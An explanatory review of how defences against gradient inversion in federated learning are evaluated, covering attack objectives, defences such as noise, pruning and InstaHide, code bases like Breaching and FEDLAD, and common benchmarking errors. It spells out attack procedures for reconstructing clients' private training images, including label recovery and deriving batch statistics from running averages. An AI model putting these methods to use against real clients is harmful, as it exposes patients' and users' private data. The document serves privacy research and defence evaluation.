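# Comparing defences against gradient leakage fairly: attack code, batch size, distance measures and common evaluation errors

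## What is being compared when two defences against gradient leakage are compared?

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as hospitals, banks or phones. In each round, the server sends the current model to the clients, each client uses its own examples to work out how the model should change, and the server averages these changes and updates the model. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, list Google's phone keyboard, healthcare and finance among its uses. Its main attraction is privacy, since the examples never leave the client.

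A gradient inversion attack tries to rebuild the training examples from the shared updates. Researchers have proposed many defences against this gradient leakage. A paper that proposes one usually ranks it against other defences by running an attack on each, scoring how close the rebuilt examples come to the originals, and putting the scores in a table.

In the simplest case, a client sends a gradient. The model's loss measures how wrong its output is on an example, and the gradient is the list of derivatives of that loss, one for each parameter of the model. In federated SGD, the client sends one gradient, computed on one batch of examples. In federated averaging, the client takes several training steps before sending the changed parameters, so the server receives only the accumulated change. Du and colleagues observe that attack papers often assume a single step, which makes the attack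 much easier.

The input to a fully connected layer can be recovered from the layer's gradient with simple algebra. The layer computes $z = Ax + b$ from its input $x$. The derivative of the loss with respect to row $i$ of $A$ is $\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,x$, and the derivative with respect to the bias $b_i$ is $\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$. Dividing the first by the second gives $x$ exactly, provided the second isn't zero. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) prove in *Inverting Gradients* that this works wherever the layer sits in the network. But image classifiers rarely begin with a fully connected layer, and averaging gradients over several examples mixes their inputs, so attacks on images mostly have to search for the input.

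The usual attacker is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the training protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives. Geiping and colleagues let the server store and process each client's update separately, but not redesign the model to suit the attack or send fake parameters. Papers differ in what they assume about the attacker, and Du and colleagues sort these assumptions into six levels. At the lowest level, the attacker knows the gradient, the model, and the size and number of the client's examples. Higher levels add general facts about images, the distribution of the client's data, the client's training settings and the internal statistics of its batch. The top level is active tampering, so an attacker at that level is no longer honest-but-curious.

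Cryptography offers a different kind of protection. Secure aggregation, for example, lets the server see only the sum of many clients' gradients. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) leave cryptographic methods out of their comparison because these methods need special set-up and add overhead. They also note that a curious server can still attack the sum.

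### A hospital project in Sweden

At least one regulator has had to judge this kind of risk. Two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, wanted to train a shared model to predict which heart failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) advised them during a pilot in autumn 2022. IMY concluded in *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023) that it could not rule out that the training would give each provider access to the other's patient data. The providers estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge and a couple of weeks of work. IMY's *English Summary* describes it as "possible, albeit cumbersome".

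According to Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, the project was not extended as a result. They present the case as one about gradient inversion, but IMY's own text named two other attacks: membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data, and model inversion, in which the attacker adjusts a made-up record until the finished model predicts readmission with near certainty. Both need the trained shared model, and the attacker IMY had in mind was the other hospital. IMY also limited its conclusion to this set-up, and its report describes how the attacks would run but tests neither. The case is therefore weak evidence about gradient inversion itself, but good evidence that people decide whether to use federated learning based on judgements about leakage. Those judgements can only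 be as good as the measurements available.

### The attack as a search

Nearly all the attacks in these comparisons solve a version of the same problem:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; D\big(\nabla_\theta L(x, y),\; g\big) + \lambda\, R(x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, which the server knows, and $L$ is the training loss. The client computes the observed gradient, $g = \nabla_\theta L(x^*, y^*)$, on its private examples $x^*$ with labels $y^*$. The attacker's current guess is $x$, with labels $y$, and $\nabla_\theta L(x, y)$ is the gradient the client would have sent if the guess were right. $D$ is the gradient-matching distance between the two gradients. $R$ is the image prior, a penalty on guesses that don't look like natural images, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. The reconstruction, $\hat{x}$, is the guess that minimises the whole expression.

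Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, set the procedure out step by step:

1. Recover the labels from the gradient.
2. Fill the guess with random noise.
3. Run the guess through the model and compute its gradient.
4. Measure the distance to the observed gradient and add the prior's penalty.
5. Change the pixels of the guess slightly, in the direction that lowers this total.
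6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a fixed number of iterations and return the last guess.

The attack changes only the pixels and keeps the model's parameters fixed. Step 5 differentiates a quantity that already contains derivatives, so each iteration takes a lot of compute. This is also why the earliest attack needed smooth networks.

Step 1 often takes almost no work. With the standard classification loss, the derivative with respect to the model's score for class $n$ is $p_n - y_n$, where $p_n$ is the predicted probability and $y_n$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. This derivative is negative only for the true class. In most networks the inputs to the last layer are never negative, so the last layer's gradient keeps that sign and the attacker can read the label from it. This is harder when a batch contains several examples, especially if two share a class.

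An attack's search for the image can fail even when the gradient contains enough information to recover it. Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021), in *See through Gradients*, ran the same attack on the same target from different random starts and got different pictures, each with roughly the right content in slightly different places. A bad reconstruction may therefore mean that the gradient hides the image, or only that the optimiser failed to find it in that run.

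### The attacks that comparisons keep using

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) started this line of attacks. Its attack starts from Gaussian noise and optimises images and labels together to minimise the squared Euclidean distance between their gradients and the observed ones, without an image prior. It worked on batches of up to 8 and images of up to 64 × 64 pixels, on networks modified to use smooth activation functions and no strides.

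Inverting Gradients, the 2020 attack of Geiping and colleagues, replaced the Euclidean distance with the cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two gradients. As a prior, it added total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. With these changes, it used the gradients of deep trained networks to reconstruct single images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It also recovered several recognisable images from a batch of 100 small ones.

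GradInversion, from Yin and colleagues, attacked larger batches of large images, with 8 to 48 ImageNet images per batch at 224 × 224 pixels. It returned to a Euclidean distance and focused on the prior. One part of the prior pulls the guess towards the network's BatchNorm statistics, the means and variances its normalisation layers use to rescale their inputs. Another part runs several random starts in parallel and penalises any that strays from their average.

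Other attacks search inside an image generator instead of among pixels. The generator is a network trained on public pictures that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into a realistic image. GIAS, the attack in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (2021), first looks for the best latent code and then adjusts the generator's parameters to reduce the remaining mismatch. GGL, the attack in *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), searches only the latent code but adapts its objective to the defence. *GIFD* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts with the latent code and then searches the generator's intermediate layers one by one, keeping each search close to where the last one ended. These attacks can produce a sharp, plausible picture from a badly damaged gradient, but it may not be the private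 picture. Guo and colleagues class the attacks that search only the latent code as giving high visual quality without recovering the original input.

Valadi and colleagues point out that the core objective of gradient inversion attacks has hardly changed since 2019. The attacks differ mostly in the prior, the distance measure and what the attacker already has. The shared objective makes comparisons easier to set up, but it can also mislead, because two runs labelled "gradient inversion" may differ in all three.

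### What each defence changes

Li and colleagues write a defence as an operation on the gradient. The client computes $g$ and sends

$$\tilde{g} = T(g) + \varepsilon$$

where $T$ is some transformation that loses information and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Several common defences fit this directly.

**Gaussian noise** leaves $T$ out and adds an independent random number to every entry. Its strength is the scale of the noise.

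**Clipping** shortens a gradient $g$ that is longer than a bound $S$ by dividing it by $\max(1, \|g\|_2/S)$. If the client clips the whole gradient at once, its direction stays the same, so clipping has no effect on an attack that uses the cosine distance. In practice, clients often clip layer by layer, which changes the layers' relative sizes and therefore the direction of the whole gradient. Clipping together with noise is the basis of differentially private training, which provably limits what anyone can learn about one example.

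**Pruning** sets the smallest gradient entries to zero. A pruning rate of 90% keeps only the largest tenth. Zhu and colleagues found that their attack stopped producing recognisable images once the rate passed about 20%. Huang and colleagues later cite the same paper for a threshold of 70%, but that was the highest rate tested. They correctly warn that a threshold found with a weak attack may not hold against a stronger one.

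**Soteria** works on a single fully connected layer. The client scores each feature entering this layer by how much it would help a reconstruction, deletes the highest-scoring share, and computes the gradient from the rest. Li and colleagues show that this amounts to masking that layer's gradient. The gradients of the other layers are sent unmasked.

**Orthogonal projection** discards the gradient's direction. The client draws a random vector $r$ and removes its component along the true gradient $g$, sending $r - \frac{\langle r, g\rangle}{\|g\|^2}\,g$. The result is orthogonal to $g$, so even the correct image's gradient scores no better on cosine distance than an unrelated vector would. This makes training harder, because a very small step in such a direction leaves the client's loss unchanged. The client therefore has to draw several candidates, try each one, and keep the one that lowers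 the loss most.

The remaining defences act before the gradient is computed. **PRECODE** adds a module to the model. The module turns an example's features into a mean and a variance, draws a random vector from the distribution they define, and passes a decoded version to the next layer. The gradient then depends on a random draw that the attacker never sees.

**MixUp** and **InstaHide** change the data. With MixUp, the client trains on weighted averages of pairs of images. InstaHide mixes an image with several others (typically four images in total) and then flips the sign of each pixel value at random, so the result looks like static to a person. Huang and colleagues report that InstaHide reduces accuracy by less than 6% on standard image datasets. Under either method, the client sends the true gradient of an altered image, so a perfect attack would recover only the altered image. Undoing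 the mixture is a separate problem for the attacker, and an evaluator has to decide whether to score the recovered image before or after that step.

### One cell of a results table

Suppose a table gives 11 decibels for noise and 14 for pruning on PSNR, a measure of pixel error on which higher means closer to the original. Noise looks like the better defence. For a defence that acts on the gradient, each of those numbers comes from a calculation of this form:

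$$\text{score} = m\Big(x^*,\; A\big(T_s(\nabla_\theta L(x^*, y^*))\big)\Big)$$

where $T_s$ is the defence at strength $s$, $A$ is the attack with all its settings, and $m$ is the reconstruction metric that the evaluator reports. The three decibels between the cells belong to the defences only if everything else in the expression is the same for both, and if the two strengths are comparable in some sense.

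How much the attack and the model matter shows up even with no defence at all. Geiping and colleagues ran their own attack and the older Euclidean one on the first 100 validation images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They used a small, smooth network (LeNet) and a deeper, more modern one (ResNet), each before and after training. The entries are average PSNR in decibels:

| Network | Euclidean attack | Cosine attack with total variation |
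|---|---|---|
| LeNet, untrained | 46.25 | 18.00 |
| LeNet, trained | 13.24 | 18.08 |
| ResNet, untrained | 10.29 | 19.83 |
| ResNet, trained | 6.90 | 13.95 |

On the untrained LeNet, the older Euclidean attack is nearly perfect and beats the newer attack by 28 decibels, but it loses in every other row of the table. A defence tested with the Euclidean attack on the trained ResNet would look excellent, because reconstructions there average only 6.90 decibels without any defence. The choice of images matters too. The Euclidean attack's average of 46.25 decibels on the untrained LeNet has a standard deviation of 12.66 over the hundred images, and in the ImageNet tests some photographs were recovered in detail while one of a black swan leaked almost nothing.

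Smaller details of the model can also decide the outcome. Valadi and colleagues attacked two versions of ResNet-18 with the same depth and width, one with normalisation before each convolution and the other with it after. In training mode, where normalisation uses the current batch's statistics, they recovered recognisable images from one version but not the other. The resistant version became vulnerable in inference mode, which uses fixed stored statistics. They also partly rebuilt an image from Swin-T, a newer classifier, but lost nearly all of it when the batch grew from one image to two. They tested only one target in each setting, so these results show that such changes can happen but give little evidence of how often.

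The reconstruction metric adds its own uncertainty. In the table above, the trained ResNet scores six decibels lower than the untrained one, but Geiping and colleagues report that the trained network's reconstructions look better.

A comparison also depends on how strongly each defence is applied, because a stronger defence can lower the model's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues measured both protection and accuracy on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with a hundred classes, where their undefended model reached 76.3% accuracy. Gaussian noise at a scale of $10^{-3}$ left accuracy at 73.3% and failed to stop their attack. At $10^{-2}$ it stopped the attack, but accuracy fell to 45.3%. A table with a single row for "Gaussian noise" could therefore correctly report the defence as either useless or effective, depending on the scale. Rounding the gradient's entries to 8-bit integers also stopped the attack,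 with accuracy at 53.7%. The rounding and the stronger noise did equally well on their test, which was whether a person could recognise the image, but accuracy was more than eight points higher with rounding. The formula for the score does not include utility, meaning how well the trained model does its job, so the evaluator has to measure it separately by training a model under each defence at the same strength used against the attack.

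## Why run the authors' own code, and what can still go wrong?

The attack and the defence in that formula are computer programs. An evaluator can use the inventors' code or write new code from the published descriptions, filling in whatever those leave out, which is usually a lot. *Gradient Leakage in Production Federated Learning*, the documentation for Plato, a framework with several attacks and defences, lists the settings for Inverting Gradients and related attacks. A user picks one of five gradient-matching distances, one of three optimisers and one of four ways to fill the first guess. The user also sets the step size and whether it shrinks, the weight of the smoothness penalty, the number of iterations and the number of fresh starts. A paper's formula fixes the distance and the form of the prior, and often little else.

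Wrong guesses mostly make an attack weaker, because its inventors chose settings that made it strong. Three papers that ran Inverting Gradients show how far versions of one attack can drift apart. They are the comparison by Huang and colleagues, the survey by Guo and colleagues, and a benchmark of attacks and defences by Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield (2024), in *FEDLAD*. All three used the cosine distance, a total variation penalty and the same optimiser, Adam. They differed on the rest:

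| Paper | Search steps | Penalty weight, CIFAR-10 | Penalty weight, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 10,000 (24,000 on ImageNet) | 0.01 to 0.1, depending on the defence | 0.1 |
| Guo and colleagues | 24,000 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Baglin and colleagues | 50 | 0.01 at batch size 8 | 0.49 at batch size 8 |

The weights roughly agree on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the largest is about half a million times the smallest. Part of that gap may arise because some programs sum the penalty over the pixels and others average it. Readers can't tell which from the weights alone, so the weights aren't enough to reproduce the attack.

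A weak attack favours a newly proposed defence. The attack recovers little from any gradient, so the new defence appears to protect the data, and a rival that would withstand a stronger attack appears no better. Reimplementing a rival defence badly also favours the new one, because the faulty version leaks more or loses more accuracy than the original. Both errors can happen without bad faith, because researchers have more reason to look for bugs when their own method does badly than when a competitor's does.

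Even a simple defence can be implemented incorrectly from a paper's description. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, define gradient pruning at rate $\alpha$ as setting the smallest $1-\alpha$ of the entries to zero, but then describe the result as keeping $1-\alpha$ of them. At their rate of 0.99, the first reading removes 1% of the entries and the second removes 99%. They almost certainly mean the second, but someone who coded the first would have a pruning baseline that does almost nothing.

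The developers of the Plato framework propose their own defence, Outpost. According to Plato, the framework's versions of two rival defences, noise and pruning, follow the code released with Soteria, which is also a defence. That doesn't make these baselines wrong, but neither Plato's developers nor Soteria's had much reason to make them strong.

### What the shared code bases fix

The most direct source for Inverting Gradients is the repository that Geiping and colleagues released with their paper. It fixes the reconstruction algorithm, including details that the formula omits, but users still have to choose the distance, the model and the number of restarts (the example command uses 32). It also requires PyTorch 1.4.0, a version of the machine learning library from January 2020. Running the code with current software therefore requires porting it, which is a small reimplementation. Since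 February 2022 the repository has pointed users to a modernised version in a newer library, Breaching.

The Breaching library, by Geiping, Liam Fowl and Yuxin Wen, separates attacks from use cases. A use case specifies the model, the data, the client's set-up and what the server may do. The attack receives only what the client and server exchange in that case, so an evaluator can change the attack without changing anything else. The library includes many attacks on images and text, but its only defences are user-level differential privacy and aggregation, and it trains no models. Anyone comparing other defences therefore has to add them, along with the accuracy measurements. The developers warn on the library's PyPI page, *Breaching*, that most of its metrics only partly measure how severe a privacy breach is.

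Breaching is still available, but its developers no longer work on it much. According to the repository's index entry, ecosyste.ms' *breaching*, an automated check on 11 August 2025 found no commits or issue activity in the previous 90 days, and the latest change came a week later. The same check found that reviewers had approved only 1 of 28 changes. The repository has no tagged releases, so a reader can't tell from "we used Breaching" which version of the code ran.

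GradAttack, the library behind Huang and colleagues' comparison, covers what Breaching leaves out. A user defines a training pipeline, applies a defence to it, trains the model, and then attacks a batch from the same pipeline, so accuracy and leakage are measured on the same implementation of the defence. Its README, Princeton-SysML's *GradAttack*, describes the library as "alpha", and the repository has no formal releases. The README's example also gives the attack the true labels, which a real server would have to work out.

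These code bases keep old attacks in use. In 2025, Guo and colleagues still chose Inverting Gradients to represent all attacks that search over pixels. *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (2024) compared defences using GradAttack's version of the same attack and the settings supplied with it. The Breaching developers still recommend GradAttack for studying defences.

### FEDLAD's benchmark

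FEDLAD puts training, defence and attack in one program. Baglin and colleagues rewrote four attacks in a common code base, starting from an existing library, AIJack, and connected it to Flower, a widely used framework for federated learning. FEDLAD attacks every 500 iterations of a 10,000-iteration training run, whereas most evaluations attack one saved copy of a model, so it can show how leakage changes as the model learns. Baglin and colleagues provide the code as supplementary material.

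For their defence comparison, they trained LeNet on CIFAR-10, attacked batches of 8 with their version of GradInversion, and averaged the results over five runs. SSIM in the table below measures how similar two images are in local brightness, contrast and structure, where a score of 1 means the images are identical. PRECODE is the module that adds a random draw inside the model. DCS is a defence in which the client searches for an image that looks unlike the private one but produces a similar gradient.

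| Defence | SSIM | PSNR (dB) | Test accuracy | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.645 | 20.2 | 42.2% | 89 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.001 | 0.575 | 18.9 | 41.3% | 100 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.01 | 0.051 | 7.5 | 40.7% | 104 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 0.015 | 5.5 | 39.1% | 99 |
| PRECODE | 0.025 | 5.8 | 38.9% | 52 |
| DCS | 0.073 | 11.6 | 36.2% | 233 |

In the FEDLAD table, noise at 0.01 ruins the reconstructions and lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points, whereas noise at the same scale lowered it by 31 points in Zhu and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100. The undefended FEDLAD model is only 42.2% accurate, while Huang and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18 reached 93.4% on the dataset FEDLAD used. A model that has learned so little has less accuracy to lose, so the table is weak evidence of how much accuracy a model worth deploying would lose to noise.

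The time column is also easy to misread. The attack takes 52 minutes against PRECODE and 89 minutes against the undefended model. Baglin and colleagues explain that the attack settles on a poor solution much earlier against PRECODE, so the shorter time doesn't mean that PRECODE speeds up training.

There is also reason to doubt FEDLAD's attack results. On CIFAR-10, Inverting Gradients came last of the four attacks on every measure, behind even the 2019 attack it was meant to replace. Its average PSNR was 5.8 decibels and its mean squared error was 0.265, which is consistent with pixel values spanning a range of one. On that scale, a plain mid-grey image is never more than 0.5 away from any pixel, so its mean squared error can't exceed 0.25, which is lower than the error FEDLAD reported for Inverting Gradients.

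Baglin and colleagues conclude that the Inverting Gradients attack is generally not very effective, but the limit they set on optimisation steps is another plausible explanation for its poor results. They gave every attack 50 steps, and Inverting Gradients was the only one using Adam. The other three used L-BFGS, which in PyTorch runs up to 20 internal iterations per step by default, so they may have searched far more in their 50 steps. The low limit is understandable, since each training run includes about twenty attacks and the GradInversion attack optimises six reconstructions at once, but it may have affected the ranking more than the quality of the attacks did.

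### GradInversion without its code

Sometimes the authors' code isn't available. Huang and colleagues named GradInversion as one of the two best attacks of 2021 but left it out of their evaluation because no implementation was available when they wrote. They planned to add it if one appeared.

The gap mattered for Huang and colleagues' conclusions. They found that Inverting Gradients worked poorly on large images once they removed some of its generous assumptions, so they tested the defences only on small ones. GradInversion was the attack built for large images. Their finding that clients can defend against the best attacks with a minor loss of accuracy therefore rests on Inverting Gradients and small images.

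They did borrow GradInversion's BatchNorm penalty, adding it to the cosine distance and total variation of Inverting Gradients in the objective they used against the defences. They left out GradInversion's penalty that keeps several parallel reconstructions close together. A reader who sees the results credited to Inverting Gradients could miss that the attack is a hybrid.

Later researchers had to rebuild the whole attack. The Breaching library includes a version, and its developers credit an earlier code release, DeepInversion, for some components. Yin also led DeepInversion, which introduced the BatchNorm penalty, so the penalty may be closer to the original than the rest of the attack is.

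FEDLAD's version of GradInversion changes more. It runs 50 steps of L-BFGS on LeNet and sets its own penalty weights, scaled by batch and image size. The standard LeNet has no BatchNorm layers, so it is unclear what the BatchNorm penalty acted on. On CIFAR-10 this version was the strongest of the four attacks by SSIM and PSNR. On ImageNet, where the original had its main success, FEDLAD's version did better than the 2019 attack on SSIM and PSNR but worse on LPIPS, a distance between images in the feature space of a trained network (0.727 against 0.525, where lower is better). Without a run that reproduces Yin and colleagues' own results, we can't tell whether LeNet is a bad target for GradInversion or the rebuilt attack is missing something.

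### Where official code stops helping

Running the authors' own code removes many of these doubts, but the evaluator also inherits their default settings. Inventors usually tune an attack on a particular model and dataset with no defence in place. Huang and colleagues found that a total variation weight of 0.01 worked best on a single undefended CIFAR-10 image. When they repeated the search for each defence, the best weight was 0.01 for InstaHide, 0.05 for pruning and 0.1 for MixUp. An evaluator who used 0.01 throughout would attack InstaHide with the best weight but MixUp with one ten times too small, which would make MixUp look safer than it is.

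Huang and colleagues' search suggests that poor tuning weakens an attack more against some defences than others, which can make a comparison of defences unfair. *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* acknowledges that lack of time may have left its search for attack settings incomplete, but argues that this shouldn't matter much because it is comparing defences, not attacks. That argument holds only if poor tuning weakens the attack equally against every defence. Valadi and colleagues were more careful and searched for strong settings in every experiment, so that they could treat a failed attack as evidence.

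Some defences make the official attack pursue the wrong goal. With sign compression, the client sends only the sign of each gradient entry, $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose the attacker has guessed the private image exactly, so that the guess has the true gradient $g$, with $m$ entries. Its cosine similarity to the compressed gradient is

$$\frac{\langle g,\ \mathrm{sign}(g)\rangle}{\|g\|_2\,\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2} = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{m}\,\|g\|_2}$$

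when no entry is zero. This equals 1 only if all the entries have the same magnitude, which they never do in practice. The correct image therefore gets an imperfect score, and a wrong one may get a better score. Pruning causes similar trouble, because the official objective rewards guesses whose gradients are zero wherever the client deleted an entry.

Wu and colleagues ran into both problems when they compared their own attack with Inverting Gradients and GIAS, and they changed the older attacks' objectives. For pruning, they measured the cosine distance only over the entries that survived. For sign compression with one example, they replaced the distance with a penalty on entries of the wrong sign:

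$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(-\nabla_i \cdot s_i,\ 0\big)^2$$

where $\nabla_i$ is an entry of the guess's gradient and $s_i$ is the sign that the client sent. The penalty is zero when all the signs agree. For larger batches, they approximated the sign function with a smooth curve.

These changes are reasonable, and Wu and colleagues describe them openly in an appendix. But the sign penalty is weak because a guess whose gradient is close to zero gets a penalty close to zero, whatever its signs. The attacker can therefore lower the penalty by finding an image that the model already classifies with confidence. A better modification might have produced a stronger baseline. The incentive here is the opposite of a defence paper's, because weak baselines make a new attack look better.

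Wu and colleagues' results on text include a case where an attack's standard objective was poor even without a defence. They tested TAG, an attack on language models, against a small model trained on Wikipedia text. TAG recovered 74% of the words and word fragments from the full gradient, but 100% when the client had compressed the gradient to signs. They found this suspicious, checked it, and attribute it to the objective they wrote for signs, which happened to work better than TAG's usual one. Anyone who has the full gradient can work out its signs, so an attacker facing no defence could also have recovered everything, and the 74% understated the leak. The effect didn't carry over to their other text task, where compression reduced TAG's accuracy from 8% to under 2%.

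An attack on InstaHide needs a modified prior because InstaHide flips pixel signs at random. The image used to compute the gradient is therefore far from smooth, and the total variation penalty pushes the search away from it. Huang and colleagues applied the penalty to the pixels' absolute values instead.

Official code can also be wrong or misleading. Huang and colleagues found that the original Inverting Gradients program silently gives the attacker the private batch's BatchNorm statistics, and other researchers have reported an error in an orthogonal-gradient defence. Results from official code therefore reflect what the authors ran, which may differ from what they described.

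### What to publish

A paper that compares defences should give the exact version of all the attack and defence code it ran. For libraries such as Breaching and GradAttack, that means the commit identifier and the PyTorch version. The paper should also name each attack unambiguously. Plato's developers call Inverting Gradients "csDLG", and *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* calls it "GradientInversion", which is easily confused with GradInversion, a different attack by Yin and colleagues.

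Researchers should publish the configuration as a file, because prose descriptions leave out settings. Plato's long list of settings is a fair guide to what the file should contain, and it should also include the strength of each defence.

A comparison should also report any deviations from the original attack. Wu and colleagues' appendix does this well, explaining why each original objective fails and giving its replacement. In the neighbouring field of attacks that recover training data from finished models, *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) extracted the core of three official attack programs, built it into its own code, and published the adapted version. When no official code exists, the results table should label the attack as a reimplementation and list any missing parts.

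Finally, the paper should reproduce the attack's original undefended result before testing any defence. FEDLAD could have done this easily, since it uses LeNet and CIFAR-10, as Geiping and colleagues did. Their attack averaged 18.08 decibels on the trained network. A run on the same 100 images, one at a time, would have shown whether the rewritten attack worked before it was tried on batches of 8. For attacks of this type, Breaching's default benchmark takes only about a day on one consumer graphics card. Rival defences need the same check against their originally reported leakage and accuracy.

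Sometimes it is unclear which published result a rerun should match. Huang and colleagues' main table gives an average LPIPS of 0.45 for an undefended batch of 16 and 0.34 for MixUp with four images, so MixUp appears to leak more than no defence. An appendix table meant to repeat these results gives 0.41 and 0.50, so MixUp appears to help. The appendix figures for MixUp and InstaHide at batch size 16 match the main table's figures for batches of 32, so someone probably copied the wrong rows. Publishing the raw scores from each run would let readers check which figures are right.

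## What is the attack told, and which model does it face?

Official attack code includes assumptions about the attacker as well as settings. Huang and colleagues found that Inverting Gradients relies on both the private batch's BatchNorm statistics and the labels of the client's examples. Geiping and colleagues mention the assumption about labels in a remark in their paper.

A BatchNorm layer rescales each channel of its input $a$ as

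$$\mathrm{BN}(a) = \gamma\,\frac{a - m}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In training mode, $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the current batch, and the layer also updates a running average of each. In inference mode, $m$ and $v$ are the stored running averages, whatever the batch contains.

The server knows $\gamma$ and $\beta$ because they are part of the model. But in training mode, $m$ and $v$ depend on the private images, and federated learning doesn't require the client to send them. An attacker who has them can rescale a guess exactly as the client rescaled the real images.

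GradInversion's main results also assume the attacker knows the batch's statistics, but the attack works out the labels from the gradient. The 2019 attack by Zhu and colleagues needed neither labels nor statistics, but they ran it on a network without BatchNorm layers, so there were no BatchNorm statistics to supply.

### Taking the assumptions away

To see how much the statistics matter, Huang and colleagues tested a client that runs its model in training mode, sends only its gradient during training, and releases its running averages once, at the end. They compared three attackers, all given the labels, on a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images and on a single ImageNet photograph.

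The first attacker had the exact statistics, as in the original code, and got the best reconstructions on both datasets. The second used the final running averages in place of the batch's own mean and variance and got poor results on both. The formula above suggests why. With the wrong $m$ and $v$, even the true images produce a different gradient from the one the client sent, so they are no longer the best match in the search.

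The third attacker inferred the statistics during the search. Each guess was rescaled with its own mean and variance, and the running averages $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ at each layer $l$ served only as a prior:

$$R_{\mathrm{BN}}(x) = \sum_l \big\|m_l(x) - \mu_l\big\|_2 + \sum_l \big\|v_l(x) - \sigma_l^2\big\|_2$$

The true batch now matches the gradient again. On CIFAR-10 this worked much better than the stand-in, though it lost some details that the first attacker recovered. On ImageNet it produced nothing recognisable, even though Huang and colleagues picked the best reconstructed image and kept the best of five runs.

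The CIFAR-10 averages show a smaller effect than the pictures do. For undefended batches of 32, removing the statistics raised the mean LPIPS only from 0.45 to 0.48. The LPIPS of the best-reconstructed image rose more, from 0.18 to 0.29.

Huang and colleagues tested the hardest label setting for the attacker, who had to search for labels and images together. This made reconstructions visibly worse on a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images. A real attacker would usually do better by first reading most of the labels from the gradient. With a single image, assuming that the label is unknown makes no difference.

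### How running averages reveal the batch

Huang and colleagues advise clients to use BatchNorm but keep the batch's statistics private. A client that sends back its whole model may unintentionally reveal these statistics, because the model includes their running averages. Valadi and colleagues (revised 2026) show how a server can recover the exact statistics from these averages.

After one training step, the layer updates its running mean by

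$$\mu_{\text{new}} = (1-\rho)\,\mu_{\text{old}} + \rho\, m$$

where $\rho$ is the momentum, the weight given to the current batch. The server sent out $\mu_{\text{old}}$ itself and receives $\mu_{\text{new}}$, so it can solve for the one unknown:

$$m = \frac{\mu_{\text{new}} - (1-\rho)\,\mu_{\text{old}}}{\rho}$$

With the usual momentum of 0.1, the private batch's mean is $m = 10\,\mu_{\text{new}} - 9\,\mu_{\text{old}}$. If a channel's running mean goes from 0.50 to 0.53, then $m = 5.3 - 4.5 = 0.8$.

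The variance works the same way, except that the attacker multiplies the result by $(n-1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of values. This is because BatchNorm normalises with the variance computed by dividing by $n$, but stores the one computed by dividing by $n-1$.

The recovery is exact only for a single local step with a known momentum. After two steps the running mean is $0.81\,\mu_{\text{old}} + 0.09\,m_1 + 0.1\,m_2$, and the server can't separate the two batches.

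Earlier attacks on clients in training mode used the new running averages themselves as the target, although nine-tenths of each was the server's own earlier value. Valadi and colleagues compared the two targets on batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, along with a third for clients that keep their running averages private. For that one, the attacker runs other images through the model and uses their statistics. They attacked the same two versions of ResNet-18 as before, with normalisation before each convolution (pre-activation) or after it (post-activation). The entries are SSIM:

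| Statistics used as the target | Pre-activation | Post-activation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, recovered from two running averages | 0.054 | 0.041 |
| Estimated from other images | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| New running averages | 0.030 | 0.013 |

The exact statistics helped on both networks, but every score was close to zero. Valadi and colleagues also judged the reconstructions by eye, and found recognisable content only for the pre-activation network. A failed reconstruction at 0.041 therefore scored slightly higher than a successful one at 0.040. The results with estimated statistics also favour the attack somewhat, because Valadi and colleagues tried several sets of other images and kept the one that gave the best reconstruction, whereas a real attacker can't check reconstructions against the private images.

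### Which mode the client trains in

In inference mode the attacker doesn't need to recover $m$ and $v$, because the client normalises with values the server already has. The search is also easier, because BatchNorm with fixed $m$ and $v$ only multiplies and shifts its input. In training mode $m$ and $v$ depend on every pixel of the guess, even for a single image, because the layer averages over positions within the image. This is consistent with the result for the post-activation ResNet-18, which leaked only in inference mode.

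*More Than Enough Is Too Much* (Wang, Hugh and Li, 2024) reports that Inverting Gradients and GradInversion depend heavily on code that sets the client's ResNet to inference mode, which isn't how clients normally train. Huang and colleagues had described this shortcut as giving the attacker the batch's statistics. In both accounts, the attacker can normalise exactly as the client did. To prevent this, the client has to keep the statistics secret under Huang and colleagues' account, but only has to train normally under Wang and colleagues'.

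Valadi and colleagues attacked three object detectors (YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR), which locate and label the objects in a picture. Each attack used a single image with known labels. In training mode, all three attacks failed, recovering only noise or a weak overall colour. In inference mode, the attack on YOLOv8-nano recovered a faint but visible outline, while the attacks on the other two still failed.

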